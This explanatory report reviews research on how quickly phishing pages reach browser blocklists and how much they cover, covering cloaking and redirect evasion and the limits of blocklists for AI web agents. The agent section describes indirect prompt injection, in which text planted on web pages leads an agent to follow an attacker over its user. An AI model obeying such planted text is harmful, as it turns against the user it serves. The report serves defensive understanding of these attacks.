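# How quickly malicious web pages are detected, and how far blocklists can protect AI agents

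## How blocklists work and what detection latency measures

A blocklist is a list of web addresses that its operator has judged malicious. Software checks the list before opening a page, and shows a warning or blocks the page if the address is listed. The most widely used blocklist is Google Safe Browsing, which protects users of Chrome, Firefox and Safari. Microsoft runs a counterpart, SmartScreen, for Edge. Both cover malware and fraud, but most of the research concerns phishing, in which a page impersonates a trusted party, such as a bank or delivery company, so that visitors hand over passwords or card numbers.

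A blocklist can only contain addresses that somebody has already found, so a new malicious page goes unblocked for a while, and some pages are never listed. Detection latency is the time from a stated starting event, such as the page going live, to the page being listed as malicious. Coverage is the share of malicious pages in a sample that the blocklist lists during the study period. Both numbers depend a good deal on the study's design.

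### From a live page to a warning

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) divides a typical phishing attack into stages. The attacker gets hold of a server, installs a copy of the target's website (often from a ready-made kit), and sends out links, mostly by email. Victims then start to visit the page. Ideally, the browser warning would be in place before the first visit, but nothing the attacker has done by then necessarily alerts a blocklist operator to the page.

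The first delay is in discovering the page. *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010), by three Google engineers, is old but remains the most detailed public description of how Google does this. At that time Google received about a thousand reports from users each day and took another five million addresses from messages in Gmail's spam filters. For privacy reasons, an address from spam entered the system only after several Gmail users had received it. *Effectively Monitoring the Health of the Anti-phishing Ecosystem* (Geer and Oest, 2021) explains that few recipients report a phishing email to the company it impersonates, and that company usually doesn't run the blocklist. Clearinghouses such as PhishTank and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, pool what different organisations find. A stream of newly reported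 addresses from such a source is called a feed.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that discovery takes a lot of time. In *PhishLang* (2024), researchers reported phishing addresses that the blocklists had missed, then watched them for up to a week. Google Safe Browsing's detection rate rose from 35% to 73% for one class of evasive pages, and SmartScreen's rose from 18% to 86% for another. Part of the rise may have happened without the reports, since the pages also got older, but such large jumps would be odd if the operators had already known about the pages. Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025) reports that a feature in the Edge browser caught a scam posing as a law-enforcement notice, and that 30% of the targeted users had seen the scam before the first user report arrived.

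The next step is to verify each candidate page. Google's 2009 system loaded the page in an automated browser, recorded its content and hosting details, and computed a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be phishing. A page that scored above 0.5 went on the list, unless it was popular, in which case a person reviewed it first. Between mid-April and mid-July 2009, the system received 446 million addresses. It dropped 227 million as invalid or as belonging to known safe sites, skipped another 203 million because it limited how often it fetched pages from any one site, and gathered complete data on 13 million. Human checking was slower. At PhishTank, where volunteers vote on submissions, the median wait was over ten hours in March 2009 and over fifty in June.

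A blocklist operator that demands less proof may list pages sooner, but it will also list many more harmless ones, because few of the pages it checks are phishing. About 1.1% of the pages in Google's data were phishing, so 100,000 candidates would contain about 1,100 phishing pages. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 990 correct listings and about 99 false ones. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, there would be about as many false listings as correct ones. Whittaker and colleagues point out that users who see that many false warnings learn to ignore them.

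Attackers also try to make phishing pages harder to discover and verify. Cloaking serves different content to different visitors, so that security scanners get a harmless page or an error message while victims see the fraud. Redirection routes the link in a message through another address before it reaches the phishing page. This hides the final address from filters that check links and makes it difficult to connect one report with another. Oest and colleagues call cloaking the norm in modern phishing, and only about 4% of the phishing emails in their data contained the final page's address.

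Once the operator has confirmed that a page is malicious, it lists the page quickly. Google's system also merged similar addresses into broader patterns, which sometimes blocked related pages that the classifier had missed. The remaining delay is in distribution, because a listing protects nobody until the browser has access to it. The same browser can show a warning on one device and not on another, depending on what each device has stored.

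### Stored lists, live checks and the alternatives

A browser can consult a blocklist in two ways. In the older one, it periodically downloads the list and stores it on the device as hashes (short fingerprints computed from the addresses). According to Google's *Local List Mode*, the browser compares each address with the stored list and contacts Google's server only to confirm a match. If there is no match, the page opens, even if Google listed it five minutes after the last download. Chrome worked this way for years, updating its list every 30 to 60 minutes, until Google (2024) announced a move to the second way, which is to check at the moment of the visit.

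In a live check, the browser asks the server about an address before or while the page loads. Google's *Real Time Mode* explains that asking about every address would be slow, so the device also keeps a list of sites that are probably harmless. The browser checks addresses on that list only against the stored threat list, and asks the server about any other address it cannot classify from the data on the device. Google's *Overview* of the current version describes this as a change from "allow-by-default" to "check-by-default".

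Stored lists are still in use. CyberInsider's *Firefox 147 tightens web security, reduces data sharing with Google* reports that Firefox moved to the stored-list form of the current version of Safe Browsing, and says this provides near real-time protection. That seems overstated, since Google's *How To Guides* warn that such protection is "only as current as the last update to the local list".

A live check shortens the distribution step but does not speed up discovery or verification. Google says its standard live check protects only against sites that Safe Browsing has already confirmed to be unsafe. A live check will therefore still miss a malicious page that has not yet been discovered and verified.

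An allowlist is a list of the only addresses or sites that software may open without further checks. An unknown page therefore faces those checks, whereas a blocklist would let it through. However, any allowlist omits most of the web, and a trusted site can carry untrusted pages. When Whittaker and colleagues compiled Google's list of safe sites by hand, they addressed the second problem by excluding sites that hosted arbitrary material from users. They also admitted only busy sites, and the final list had 2,778.

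Blocklists and allowlists are forms of reputation-based protection, in which software decides whether to open a page using existing records about its address or domain. Client-side detection examines the page itself in the browser, without waiting for a listing. It can catch pages that no crawler has visited, and pages that show crawlers something different from what visitors see. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes how certain warning signs cause a small language model on the device to examine the page, after which Safe Browsing uses the model's output to help make the final decision. *PhishLang* makes the whole decision on the device. Microsoft's *Scareware blocker* looks for behaviour such as a page taking over the full screen, and Microsoft presents it as protection for the time before SmartScreen can act. A page caught in one user's browser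 can also be added to the blocklist for everyone else.

### Where the clock starts

Suppose an attacker registers a domain at 10:00 on 3 March and leaves it idle for two weeks. The other events in the table all happen on 17 March, and Google adds the page to its blocklist at 18:00 that day. The dates are invented, but researchers do measure detection latency from each of these starting events.

| Starting event | Time | Latency to listing at 18:00 on 17 March |
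|---|---|---|
| Attacker registers the domain | 3 March, 10:00 | 14 days 8 hours |
| Page goes live | 17 March, 08:00 | 10 hours |
| First victim opens the page | 17 March, 10:00 | 8 hours |
| Someone first reports the page | 17 March, 14:00 | 4 hours |
| Address first appears in a feed | 17 March, 15:30 | 2 hours 30 minutes |

For the same page and the same blocklist, the longest latency is more than 130 times the shortest. The latency in every row would be forty minutes longer for a browser whose stored list next updates at 18:40.

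Detection latency looks longest when measured from domain registration. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains and found a median of 42.4 days from registration to detection. The median was 16.3 days for domains that attackers had registered for phishing and 86 days for legitimate sites they had broken into. The count for a hacked site includes all the time before the attack, so it is a very poor measure of how quickly blocklists work. Even for domains registered for phishing, it includes any time the domain sat unused. These figures are better suited to measuring how long a domain registrar had to step in.

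A page's launch is the natural starting point for measuring visitors' exposure, but outsiders rarely know when it happened. Researchers therefore plant harmless imitation pages, whose launch they can time to the minute. Measuring from the first victim's visit comes closest to measuring harm, but it requires traffic records that few people have. Oest and colleagues had such records from a large financial company and found that detection came an average of about nine hours after the first victim's visit. Measuring from the first report shows how quickly a blocklist operator acts once told about a page, but excludes the time taken to discover it.

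Feeds are the easiest source to work with, and much of the large-scale evidence comes from them. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measures latency from when an address appears in the APWG feed to when Google Safe Browsing lists it. Lim and colleagues use the same feed but count an appearance there as detection, so the event that starts the measurement in one study ends it in the other. Latency measured from a feed can also be negative, when Google lists a page before the feed does. Pages that nobody reported to the feed are missing from the sample, however large the sample is.

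### Coverage, and which average to believe

Studies compute latency only over the pages that were eventually listed, because a page that never reaches the blocklist has no latency. In the 2020 test results that Geer and Oest reproduce, Google and Microsoft both blocked 0% of the most evasive group of test pages, so the latency for that group is given as "N/A".

Less extreme cases are easier to misread. Imagine a blocklist that catches 20 pages out of 100, all within ten minutes, and a rival that catches 90 with an average delay of three hours. The first has much the better latency and, for most purposes, is much the worse blocklist. If it improved and began to catch some of the difficult pages after a day or two, its average latency would go up. What a visitor wants to know is the chance that a malicious page is on the list at the moment of the visit, and for that the two figures have to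 be multiplied:

share of all pages blocked by time *t* = coverage × share of the eventually listed pages that are on the list by time *t*

With coverage of 80% and a median latency of two hours, the list blocks 40% of the sample at the two-hour mark.

Coverage also needs a cut-off. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) counts detection or removal within one week of an address's first appearance in the dataset, and its blocklist checks ran every ten minutes until the page went offline. Lee and colleagues also count listings made after the page went offline, which raise coverage without protecting anyone who visited while the page was up. A page's lifespan is how long it stays reachable after a study first sees it, and detection latency means little unless it is compared with that lifespan.

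Average latency also depends on whether it is reported as a median or a mean. If five pages reach the list after 1, 1, 2, 3 and 593 hours, the median, or middle value, is 2 hours, but the mean is 120 hours, or five days. Latency data nearly always have this shape, with most listings early and a few extremely late. In the registration study by Lim and colleagues, the median was 42.4 days and the mean was 286.2. The median better describes a typical listed page, while the mean mostly reflects the latest listings. Those late listings may matter more than their number suggests if they are also the pages that draw the most victims.

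### When an agent opens the page

A web agent is an AI system that opens, reads and acts on web pages for a user. An AI browser, such as ChatGPT Atlas or Perplexity Comet, is a browser with a built-in web agent. To find and order a replacement part, for example, the agent picks a link, loads the page, and passes the page's text or a screenshot to a language model together with the user's request. The model then chooses the next step, such as clicking, filling in a form, opening another page or sending a message. The agent repeats these steps until the task is done.

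A page built to deceive people can also deceive an AI agent without any changes. If the agent mistakes a fake shop for a real one, it may enter the user's card number, as the user might have.

The other danger, indirect prompt injection, is specific to agents. An attacker places text in outside content to make an AI system follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. This can work because the model receives the page and the user's request as parts of the same input and has to work out which parts have authority. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble the manipulation of people, with a plausible story around the instruction. One 2025 attack, written as an ordinary-looking office email, succeeded in half of the tests. According to OpenAI, filters placed in front of a model usually miss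 such text because recognising it is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

Blocklists can struggle with text meant to attack a language model because it may sit at an address with an excellent reputation. OpenAI gives an edited Wikipedia article as an example of an early attack. A phishing classifier would not necessarily help either. Whittaker and colleagues defined a phishing page as one that claims, without permission, to act for a third party, and a page containing a paragraph meant for a language model need not impersonate anyone.

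## Phishing measurements of 2019 and 2020: planted pages and victim visits

The founding measurements of detection latency come from three papers published in 2019 and 2020: *PhishFarm*, *PhishTime* and *Sunrise to Sunset*. Researchers from Arizona State University and PayPal did most of the work, and Google staff joined them for *Sunrise to Sunset*. Earlier studies had mostly taken phishing addresses from feeds, but for *PhishFarm* and *PhishTime* the researchers launched their own harmless phishing pages. For *Sunrise to Sunset*, they tracked victims' visits to real phishing pages.

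The exact figures are dated. Vendors have since fixed several faults that the researchers reported. Chrome now makes live checks, and its in-browser classifier also feeds Google's blocklist, according to *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*. The same paper counts Opera among the browsers that use Google's list, but Opera had a separate one when the researchers tested it. A 2025 study of 286,237 real phishing addresses found that Google listed fewer than one in five, far below the rates for planted pages. The older experiments are still useful, mainly because the researchers changed one thing at a time and could often work out why a list had missed a page.

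### PhishFarm: one report per page

For *PhishFarm* (2019), Oest, Safaei and colleagues put up 2,380 copies of PayPal's login page, with PayPal's permission. Each copy had its own previously unused .com domain and a login form that sent no data. The researchers reported each page to an anti-phishing organisation, then had ordinary desktop browsers open it at least every ten minutes for 72 hours. The server showed these browsers a blank page so that the checks would not alert anyone. A program searched screenshots for the red of a warning page.

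A pilot in mid-2017 used 400 pages and ten organisations, and the main test in July 2018 used 1,980 pages and five organisations. In the main test, each organisation received reports of a different set of 396 pages, made up of 66 without cloaking and 66 for each of five kinds of cloaking. Two kinds filtered visitors by country and one by device. Another turned away known security crawlers, and the last showed the phishing content only after a script had run in the browser.

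Of the pages that a crawler tried to visit, 49.4% of the plain ones and 23.0% of the cloaked ones eventually triggered a warning in at least one browser. The first warning took an average of 126 minutes for plain pages and 238 minutes for cloaked ones. The outcome depended heavily on who received the report, so these averages are a poor guide to any single blocklist.

| Organisation that received the report | Plain pages listed | Mean time to listing, plain pages | Cloaked pages listed, from worst kind to best |
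|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 97% | 1 h 52 min | 0–95% |
| APWG | 58% | 3 h 14 min | 0–80% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 21% | 9 h 8 min | 0–45% |
| PayPal | 17% | 11 h 15 min | 0–29% |
| PhishTank | 11% | 6 h 26 min | 0–14% |

Google listed 64 of the 66 plain pages reported to it, nearly half of all the plain pages listed anywhere in the main test. Yet none of the pages reported to Google set off a warning in Edge, Internet Explorer or Opera, so Google's findings did not seem to reach the other lists. Reports to the APWG led to warnings in all the desktop browsers, but for fewer pages and more slowly.

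Cloaking did not significantly change when a crawler first tried to visit. The median first attempt came 50 to 53 minutes after the report for every kind of page. But crawlers fetched 97% of the plain pages they tried and only 61% of the cloaked ones. The kind of cloaking also affected whether Google listed a page. Google listed 95% of the pages that filtered by country in one of the two ways tested, and 3% of those that did it the other way. *PhishFarm* traces much of this gap to how Google's crawler behaved after a failed first visit.

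This test probably understates how well SmartScreen worked. In the pilot, some of the planted addresses contained PayPal's name or reassuring words, and Microsoft's browsers blocked many of these immediately, before any crawler had visited. For the main test, the researchers switched to random English words to keep the wording of the address from affecting the comparison, and the instant warnings disappeared. Real attackers use both kinds of address. In the data for *Sunrise to Sunset*, about 28% of phishing addresses had a deceptive domain name and about 29% had no deceptive wording.

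### PhishTime: many reports per page

When a page in *PhishFarm* went unlisted, the blocklist operator might never have heard of it, or might have looked at it and failed to recognise it as phishing. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) tried to rule out the first explanation by reporting most pages to six organisations at once. They sent addresses directly to Google and the APWG, and emailed them to PhishTank, PayPal, the security company Netcraft and the US government's computer emergency team. They launched 2,862 pages in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020, and watched each page for a week.

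The researchers first examined 4,393 real phishing addresses that targeted PayPal, so that they could choose realistic kinds of evasion. Most of the addresses reached a blocklist promptly. The researchers studied 183 that were still unlisted two hours after they had reported them. Of these, 96 went offline without ever being listed, after an average observed lifespan of 17 hours. At least 146 of the 183 used server-side cloaking, and 177 were linked from emails through a redirect. The researchers copied these techniques in their planted pages.

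The table gives coverage within a week, then the time from report to listing, in hours and minutes. Each time is an average of the medians from the separate rounds. The Google, SmartScreen and Opera columns are for desktop browsers.

| Type of planted page | Google Safe Browsing | SmartScreen | Opera | Mobile Chrome and Safari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.9%, 0:57 | 93.2%, 2:48 | 60.5%, 0:55 | 57.8%, 17:30 |
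| Cloaked | 94.2%, 0:59 | 100%, 3:04 | 46.7%, 0:47 | 0% |
| Cloaked, reached through a cloaked redirect | 84.3%, 2:43 | 86.6%, 10:01 | 51.9%, 2:33 | 9.3%, 11:19 |
| Hidden until the visitor interacts with the page | 0% | 0%, except one batch at 42.6% | 0% | 0% |

By the calculation in the previous section, Google was blocking about 46% of the plain pages 57 minutes after they were reported. SmartScreen took ten hours to block about 43% of the cloaked pages behind redirects.

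Basic cloaking on its own hardly affected desktop coverage, except in Opera. *PhishFarm* had found otherwise, but under different reporting conditions. With six organisations alerted, crawlers visited repeatedly from many places, and cloaking turned away a smaller share of their requests over time. Oest and colleagues concluded that single kinds of cloaking are a much smaller threat than combinations. They also think that *PhishFarm* underestimated the blocklists' speed, especially for plain pages, because each page was reported only once.

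The averages for plain pages include one bad round out of six. In the other five, Google listed at least 98% of these pages and SmartScreen listed all of them. In September 2019, coverage fell to 65% for Google, 61% for SmartScreen and 22% for Opera. The researchers checked that their reports had gone out, repeated the test and got the same result. They eventually found that crawler visits prompted by reports to PayPal had mostly stopped. PayPal later acknowledged the problem and fixed it. Other causes may have contributed, but Google's coverage dropped by a third when PayPal's system failed, even though the researchers also reported pages directly to Google.

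The blocklists missed almost all the pages that stayed hidden until the visitor did something. The researchers launched 324 of these pages in six batches of 54. SmartScreen listed 23 pages from one batch because it misclassified their disguised code as malware, and no other list caught any. The summary by Geer and Oest leaves out that exception. Doupé's keynote talk *Wild Wild Phish* describes another test with 150 pages of this type, in which Edge blocked 21 and Chrome and Opera blocked none.

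Pages that wait for an action were still rare among real attacks in 2019. Only eight of the 96 pages that never reached a list worked this way. But evasion that runs in the visitor's browser was spreading. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) examined 112,005 phishing sites collected over 14 months, and Doupé reports that 23% of them used script-based cloaking in 2018 and 34% in 2019. Script-based cloaking covers more than pages that wait for an action, so these percentages are not the share that would have escaped every list.

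### Weaker protection on phones

*PhishFarm* found that mobile Chrome and Safari showed no warning for any planted page in 2017 or 2018, even when the desktop versions blocked it. Mobile Firefox showed warnings in the pilot but no longer did by the main test. Google had moved phones to a new way of fetching the blocklist that was designed to use less data but did not work properly. The researchers told Google, Apple and Mozilla in February 2018, found the fault still there in July, and contacted Google and Mozilla again. Mozilla fixed Firefox in mid-September, and Google fixed its service a few days later.

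In the main test, no blocklist caught any page built to open only on mobile devices, although crawlers had fetched many of them. Google also addressed this weakness. When the researchers put up more of these pages after Google's changes, reports to Google, the APWG and PayPal led to listings.

The gap between desktop and mobile had narrowed by the time of *PhishTime* but was still wide. Mobile Chrome and Safari blocked 58% of plain pages, with a median delay of more than 17 hours, and mobile Opera blocked about 4%. Desktop Chrome blocked every page that opened only on phones, while mobile Chrome blocked none of them. Mobile Firefox, which checked the full desktop list, matched its desktop version throughout.

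After the last round, the researchers sent their findings to the vendors. Google acknowledged the mobile gap and was working to close it when the paper came out. Opera added new sources of phishing addresses and reported that these also removed the differences between its desktop and mobile warnings. *PhishTime* includes no measurements made after these changes, so its mobile figures are not reliable evidence about phones today.

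### What victims experienced

Researchers know when a planted page launched, and they can fairly compare two pages that differ in only one respect. But its link isn't sent in thousands of messages that spam filters could check, and it has no victims to complain to a bank. The researchers report the page themselves straight after launch, so the 57 minutes in *PhishTime* does not include the time it takes to discover a real attack.

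The artificial conditions could also have slowed detection. A large phishing campaign may produce many reports from different people, while each *PhishFarm* page had only one. The random addresses and aged domains gave automated systems few warning signs to detect. However, every page in *PhishTime* imitated the same brand with the same design, which might have made pages in later rounds easier to recognise.

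*Sunrise to Sunset* supplies the missing victims. Phishing pages often load images or scripts from the website they imitate, or send the victim there afterwards. The imitated company can see these requests in its own logs. Oest and colleagues used a year of such records, from October 2018 to September 2019, from a large financial company that they do not name. The records covered 404,628 phishing addresses. They included 4.8 million visits that the company could link to known customers' accounts. (The paper's abstract speaks of 4.8 million victims, but its table counts visits.)

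On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit and the last. The attackers usually seem to have tested the page about an hour before the first victim came. Detection came 8 hours 44 minutes after the first victim's visit, but "detection" here means only that the page had appeared in a phishing feed, either the APWG's or the company's own. Browsers may not yet have been blocking it.

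About 62% of victims visited before detection. The published shares are 62.73% before and 37.73% after, which add up to 100.46%, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. These percentages count only visitors whose accounts the attackers later entered or used for fraud, so they come closer to measuring harm than a count of everyone who opened a page.

Browser warnings took effect over the few hours after detection. The researchers estimated this from how the share of successful attacks changed in browsers with built-in warnings. Relative to its level just before detection, that share fell to 72% after one hour and 44% after two, and it stayed below 10% from the seventh hour. Based on the combined averages, warnings reached their full effect roughly 16 hours after the first victim arrived, about five hours before the typical attack ended.

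Discovery seems to have taken much of that time. For the phishing emails in the study, recipients first reported a campaign an average of 9.6 hours after it began. *PhishTime* suggests that Google could blocklist a plain page within an hour of a report, so faster checking by Google would have left most of the early victims unprotected, and earlier discovery would have helped them far more.

Phishing attacks also differed widely from the average. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the visits by known customers. One operation on a hacked website drew 145,306 visits over 259 days. The 21-hour figure is for individual phishing addresses, but attackers often moved to a new address on the same domain when a blocklist flagged the old one. When the researchers grouped addresses by domain, the average campaign lasted 13.6 days.

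*PhishTime* helps explain how this was possible. In one experiment, the researchers put new pages on domains they had already used for phishing. Only 4.3% of the new addresses were blocked from the start, so a domain's bad history gave new visitors very little immediate protection. Blocklist operators have good reason to be careful about blocking a whole domain, since blocking a hacked website would also cut off its legitimate pages.

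Most of the recorded victim visits also came from the devices with the weakest protection. Phones and tablets running Android or iOS accounted for 63% of the visits from known customers, and mobile Chrome and Safari together accounted for 52%. The good desktop results in *PhishTime* therefore applied to a minority of these visits.

All of this data comes from one company's customers. The method covered about 39% of the known phishing hostnames that imitated the company, because the others loaded nothing from its website and sent no visitors back to it. It also missed attacks that never appeared in a feed, since the researchers needed a feed to identify visits from phishing pages. If those attacks lasted longer than the rest, which seems likely, the real window for attackers was longer than 21 hours.

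### How much depends on reports

*PhishTime* provides the clearest evidence that blocklisting depends on who reports a page and how. Google listed 98% of the plain and lightly cloaked pages that the researchers reported only to the APWG. It listed 16% of similar pages reported only to PayPal, although the faulty round in September 2019 lowered that figure.

The contents of a report mattered just as much. In one round, the researchers reported 54 cloaked pages to Google by address alone and another 54 with a screenshot and the page's source code. Google listed 20% of the first batch and 91% of the second. The median time to listing was 38 minutes for pages reported by address alone and over ten hours for those reported with evidence. However, coverage of the two batches was equal after five hours, and after that it grew only for the batch with evidence.

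*PhishLang*, published in 2024, includes a similar test on real phishing pages. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the researchers ran their own detector on websites that had just obtained security certificates. They checked the pages against Google Safe Browsing, SmartScreen, PhishTank and OpenPhish (a public list of phishing addresses), then reported the pages each list had missed and checked again. The results below cover 2,500 pages. The evasive column combines the paper's five groups, weighted by size.

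| List | Plain pages: before report → after | Evasive pages: before report → after |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 51% → 84% | 47% → 74% |
| SmartScreen | 34% → 74% | 29% → 77% |
| PhishTank | 15% → 37% | 7% → 25% |
| OpenPhish | 23% → 47% | 14% → 34% |

Every list initially covered a smaller share of evasive pages than of other pages. The gap was small for Google overall, but larger for certain groups. Google's rise from 35%, mentioned earlier, was for pages that used script-based evasion. The later figure is 73% in the paper's text but 70% in its table. Google also listed 41% of pages protected by a human-verification test or a QR code before the researchers reported them, and 66% afterwards. These pages are only loosely comparable to those planted in 2019, but Google was clearly no longer missing every page of this general type.

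The caveat that pages also got older is especially important here, because the detector typically reached a verdict within nine minutes, so many pages were probably very new when the researchers first checked the lists. For ethical reasons, the researchers reported every page that a list had missed, which left no unreported group for comparison. The increases are best read as an upper limit on the reports' effect.

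A second problem is that the sample contains only pages that the researchers' own detector recognised, and the detector made some mistakes. Two people checked about 2,500 flagged pages by hand and confirmed 2,388 as phishing, so a few of the pages that blocklists seemed to miss may not have been phishing. Even so, the results fit with *PhishTime* in suggesting that much of the protection browsers provide depends on someone outside the blocklist company finding and reporting the page.

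Planted pages and one-off evaluations can only catch failures that occur during the study. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes permanent measurement, led by Brad Wardman and Adam Oest of PayPal. The APWG already records when each phishing address enters its exchange. The new system would also record how long it takes for a browser to block the address, if one ever does, and when the page goes offline. Analysts could then see how many pages reached a blocklist while they were still dangerous.

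APWG's practical reason for doing this is that its members see many addresses that experts have reported but that never reach a browser's list. Geer and Oest add that the records would help to separate failures of reporting from failures of detection. The records would also help readers interpret the usual counts of phishing sites, since a rise in attacks matters less if browsers are blocking them sooner. Geer and Oest wrote in 2021 that the APWG was building the system, but the APWG's own description is still worded as a proposal. The clock would start when an address enters the exchange, so the system, like other measurements based on feeds, would miss any time before that and any address that never enters.

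## The 2025 study of 286,237 phishing addresses

In *7 Days Later*, Lee and colleagues followed 286,237 real phishing addresses and found only 18.41% of them on Google's list, whereas Google listed more than 90% of the plain phishing pages in the planted-page experiments. Real pages are probably harder to catch than planted ones, which explains some of the gap. But several of the paper's figures contradict each other, and the researchers may have missed some of Google's listings.

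### How the study worked

The addresses came from the APWG feed. An automated browser opened each address and saved a screenshot, the page's code, the server's response and any redirects. It revisited each address every 30 minutes until three visits in a row failed. During the five-month study, the researchers also downloaded about 10.2 million entries from Google's blocklist and searched them for the phishing addresses.

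About 42% of the sites failed at least one visit, so the researchers counted a site as offline only after three failures. Even so, 9,164 addresses started working again after three failures, which means some recorded lifespans may be too short. The crawler imitated an ordinary visitor, but a page that detected it could return an error and appear offline.

Lee and colleagues describe the pages that went offline as taken down, although their records don't show who was responsible. A registrar or hosting company may have removed them, or the attacker may have abandoned them. Of the 90,356 domains they examined, 67% no longer led to a server. For another 27%, the server still responded but the page was missing.

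### Lifespan, coverage and time to listing

The table shows the main results. Both lifespan and time to listing start from the feed.

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan, all addresses | 54.04 h | 5.46 h |
| Lifespan, addresses that Google listed (18.41%) | 55.89 h | 7.86 h |
| Lifespan, addresses that Google did not list (81.59%) | 35.96 h | 2.67 h |
| Time to listing, all listed addresses | 108.73 h | 5.80 h |
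| Time to listing, direct addresses | 68.27 h | 4.89 h |
| Time to listing, redirected addresses | 130.89 h | 5.73 h |

Half of the pages were gone within five and a half hours. The mean lifespan was ten times as long because some pages stayed up for weeks.

When Google listed a page, it typically took slightly longer to do so than the typical page stayed online. The formula in the first section implies that Google had listed about 9% of the sample 5.8 hours after the addresses reached the feed, and by then more than half of the pages were offline.

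The pages that Google listed tended to stay up longer than the ones it missed. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Google prioritizes high-impact sites. It could equally be because Google has more time to find pages that stay up longer.

Redirection seems to affect whether Google lists an address more than how quickly it lists it. The median delay was only 50 minutes longer for redirected addresses, but the researchers calculate that Google was 8.24 times less likely to list them. They don't report how many addresses in the sample were redirects, but the ratio fits the other published figures only if redirects made up between 75% and 83% of the sample, depending on whether "less likely" refers to odds or to rates. Google would then have listed between 46% and 69% of the direct addresses and only 8% or 9% of the redirected ones. These are inferences from a single ratio, but if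 they are roughly right, redirection explains most of the low coverage.

The researchers also found 1,994 groups of addresses that used redirection heavily. Google had listed addresses from 189 of these groups, but its listings included the final destination for only 29 of them. If the destination isn't listed, other links to it can keep working. In one campaign against Instagram users, the attackers changed the redirect destination nine times in 24 hours.

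### Differences between brands

The sample covers 1,654 imitated brands, but Facebook and the US Postal Service (USPS) account for 38% of the addresses. The table includes the five brands for which the researchers report the average time Google took to add a phishing address to its blocklist.

| Brand imitated | Addresses | Mean lifespan | Median lifespan | Average time to listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
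| Facebook | 77,525 | 56.6 h | 8.7 h | 151 h |
| USPS | 32,089 | 44.1 h | 1.8 h | 30.5 h |
| AT&T | 9,811 | 41.2 h | 9.4 h | 20.9 h |
| Instagram | 4,746 | 54.1 h | 12.6 h | 143 h |
| DHL | 3,633 | 62.0 h | 1.9 h | 105 h |

Half of the fake parcel pages disappeared in under two hours. Lee and colleagues suggest that these attackers prefer short, aggressive campaigns. But some parcel scams lasted much longer. Among the ten most imitated brands, pages copying Evri, a British parcel company, had both the shortest median lifespan (1.7 hours) and the longest mean (73.9 hours).

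On average, Google listed fake AT&T pages fastest and fake Facebook pages slowest, but a few very late listings could have produced most of the difference. The paper has no medians by brand, so it doesn't show how long Google took to list a typical fake USPS page.

### Figures that do not fit together

The mean lifespans are inconsistent. If 18.41% of the addresses lasted 55.89 hours on average and the other 81.59% lasted 35.96 hours, the overall mean should be about 39.6 hours, but the published figure is 54.04. The mean times to listing are also inconsistent. The means for direct and redirected addresses, weighted by the number of addresses in each group, combine to about 92 hours, but the published overall mean is 108.73.

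The number of visits raises further doubts. The crawler made 2,742,542 visits, or 9.58 per address, which at half-hour intervals covers about 4.8 hours. An average lifespan of 54 hours would have required about 108 visits per address, or 31 million in total. At its stated speed of 250 addresses a minute, the crawler could have made that many visits in under three months, so limited capacity doesn't explain the shortfall. The researchers also write that 38,911 sites, "25% of the total", received more than 18 visits, but 38,911 is 13.6% of 286,237. It is 25% of about 156,000, so some of the statistics may come from a smaller set of addresses than others.

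The paper's averages by order of detection also seem inconsistent. It reports that pages Google listed before they reached the feed lasted 375 hours on average, and pages it listed afterwards lasted 167 hours. Almost every listed page must belong to one of these two groups, yet the average for all listed pages is 56 hours, lower than either. Some of these figures may be delays between one detection and another, mislabelled as lifespans.

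The medians are more reliable than the means, because errors about a few very long-lived pages barely change them. However, the overall median time to listing, 5.80 hours, is higher than the medians for both direct and redirected addresses, which is impossible if those two groups make up the whole. The discrepancy is about four minutes, compared with 17 hours for the mean.

#### How many pages did Google list while they were still up?

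The paper is unclear about how often Google detected phishing sites before they went down, because the researchers use the figure 83.93% in three ways. In the abstract, they write that 83.93% of phishing sites were down before Google detected them. Google never listed 81.59% of the addresses. If those count as down before detection, about another 2% of all addresses were listed after their pages went down, and the remaining 16% were listed while their pages were still up.

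In the body of the paper, however, Lee and colleagues apply the same percentage to Google's detections. On that reading, only 16.07% of the 18.41% that Google detected reached the list in time. That is about 3% of all addresses (0.1841 × 0.1607), a far worse result for Google.

The researchers also write that Google's average detection time of 108.73 hours "lags behind 83.93% of site takedowns". This wording suggests a simpler calculation, in which 83.93% is the share of pages that went offline within 108.73 hours. That share would not show whether Google had listed any particular page in time.

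This third reading fits the rest of the paper best. Lee and colleagues report that the remaining 16.07% of sites lasted another 172.81 hours, for a total lifespan of about 12 days. Adding 172.81 hours to the average of 108.73 hours gives that total, but this treats every page as though Google had listed it at the same age.

The 3% figure is also hard to reconcile with the medians. Listed pages stayed up for a median of 7.86 hours, and Google's median time to listing was 5.80 hours. Google could still have listed 84% of them after they went down, but only if most of the pages it listed quickly had disappeared even more quickly. The study therefore supports the conclusion that Google listed at most about 18% of the addresses while the page was up, with 3% as a pessimistic reading.

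#### Pages that changed their appearance

Lee and colleagues also compared screenshots of 71,665 sites. The median lifespan was 1.93 hours for sites with one visual change and about 17 days for those with at least 100. They conclude that changing a page's appearance helps it evade detection and survive.

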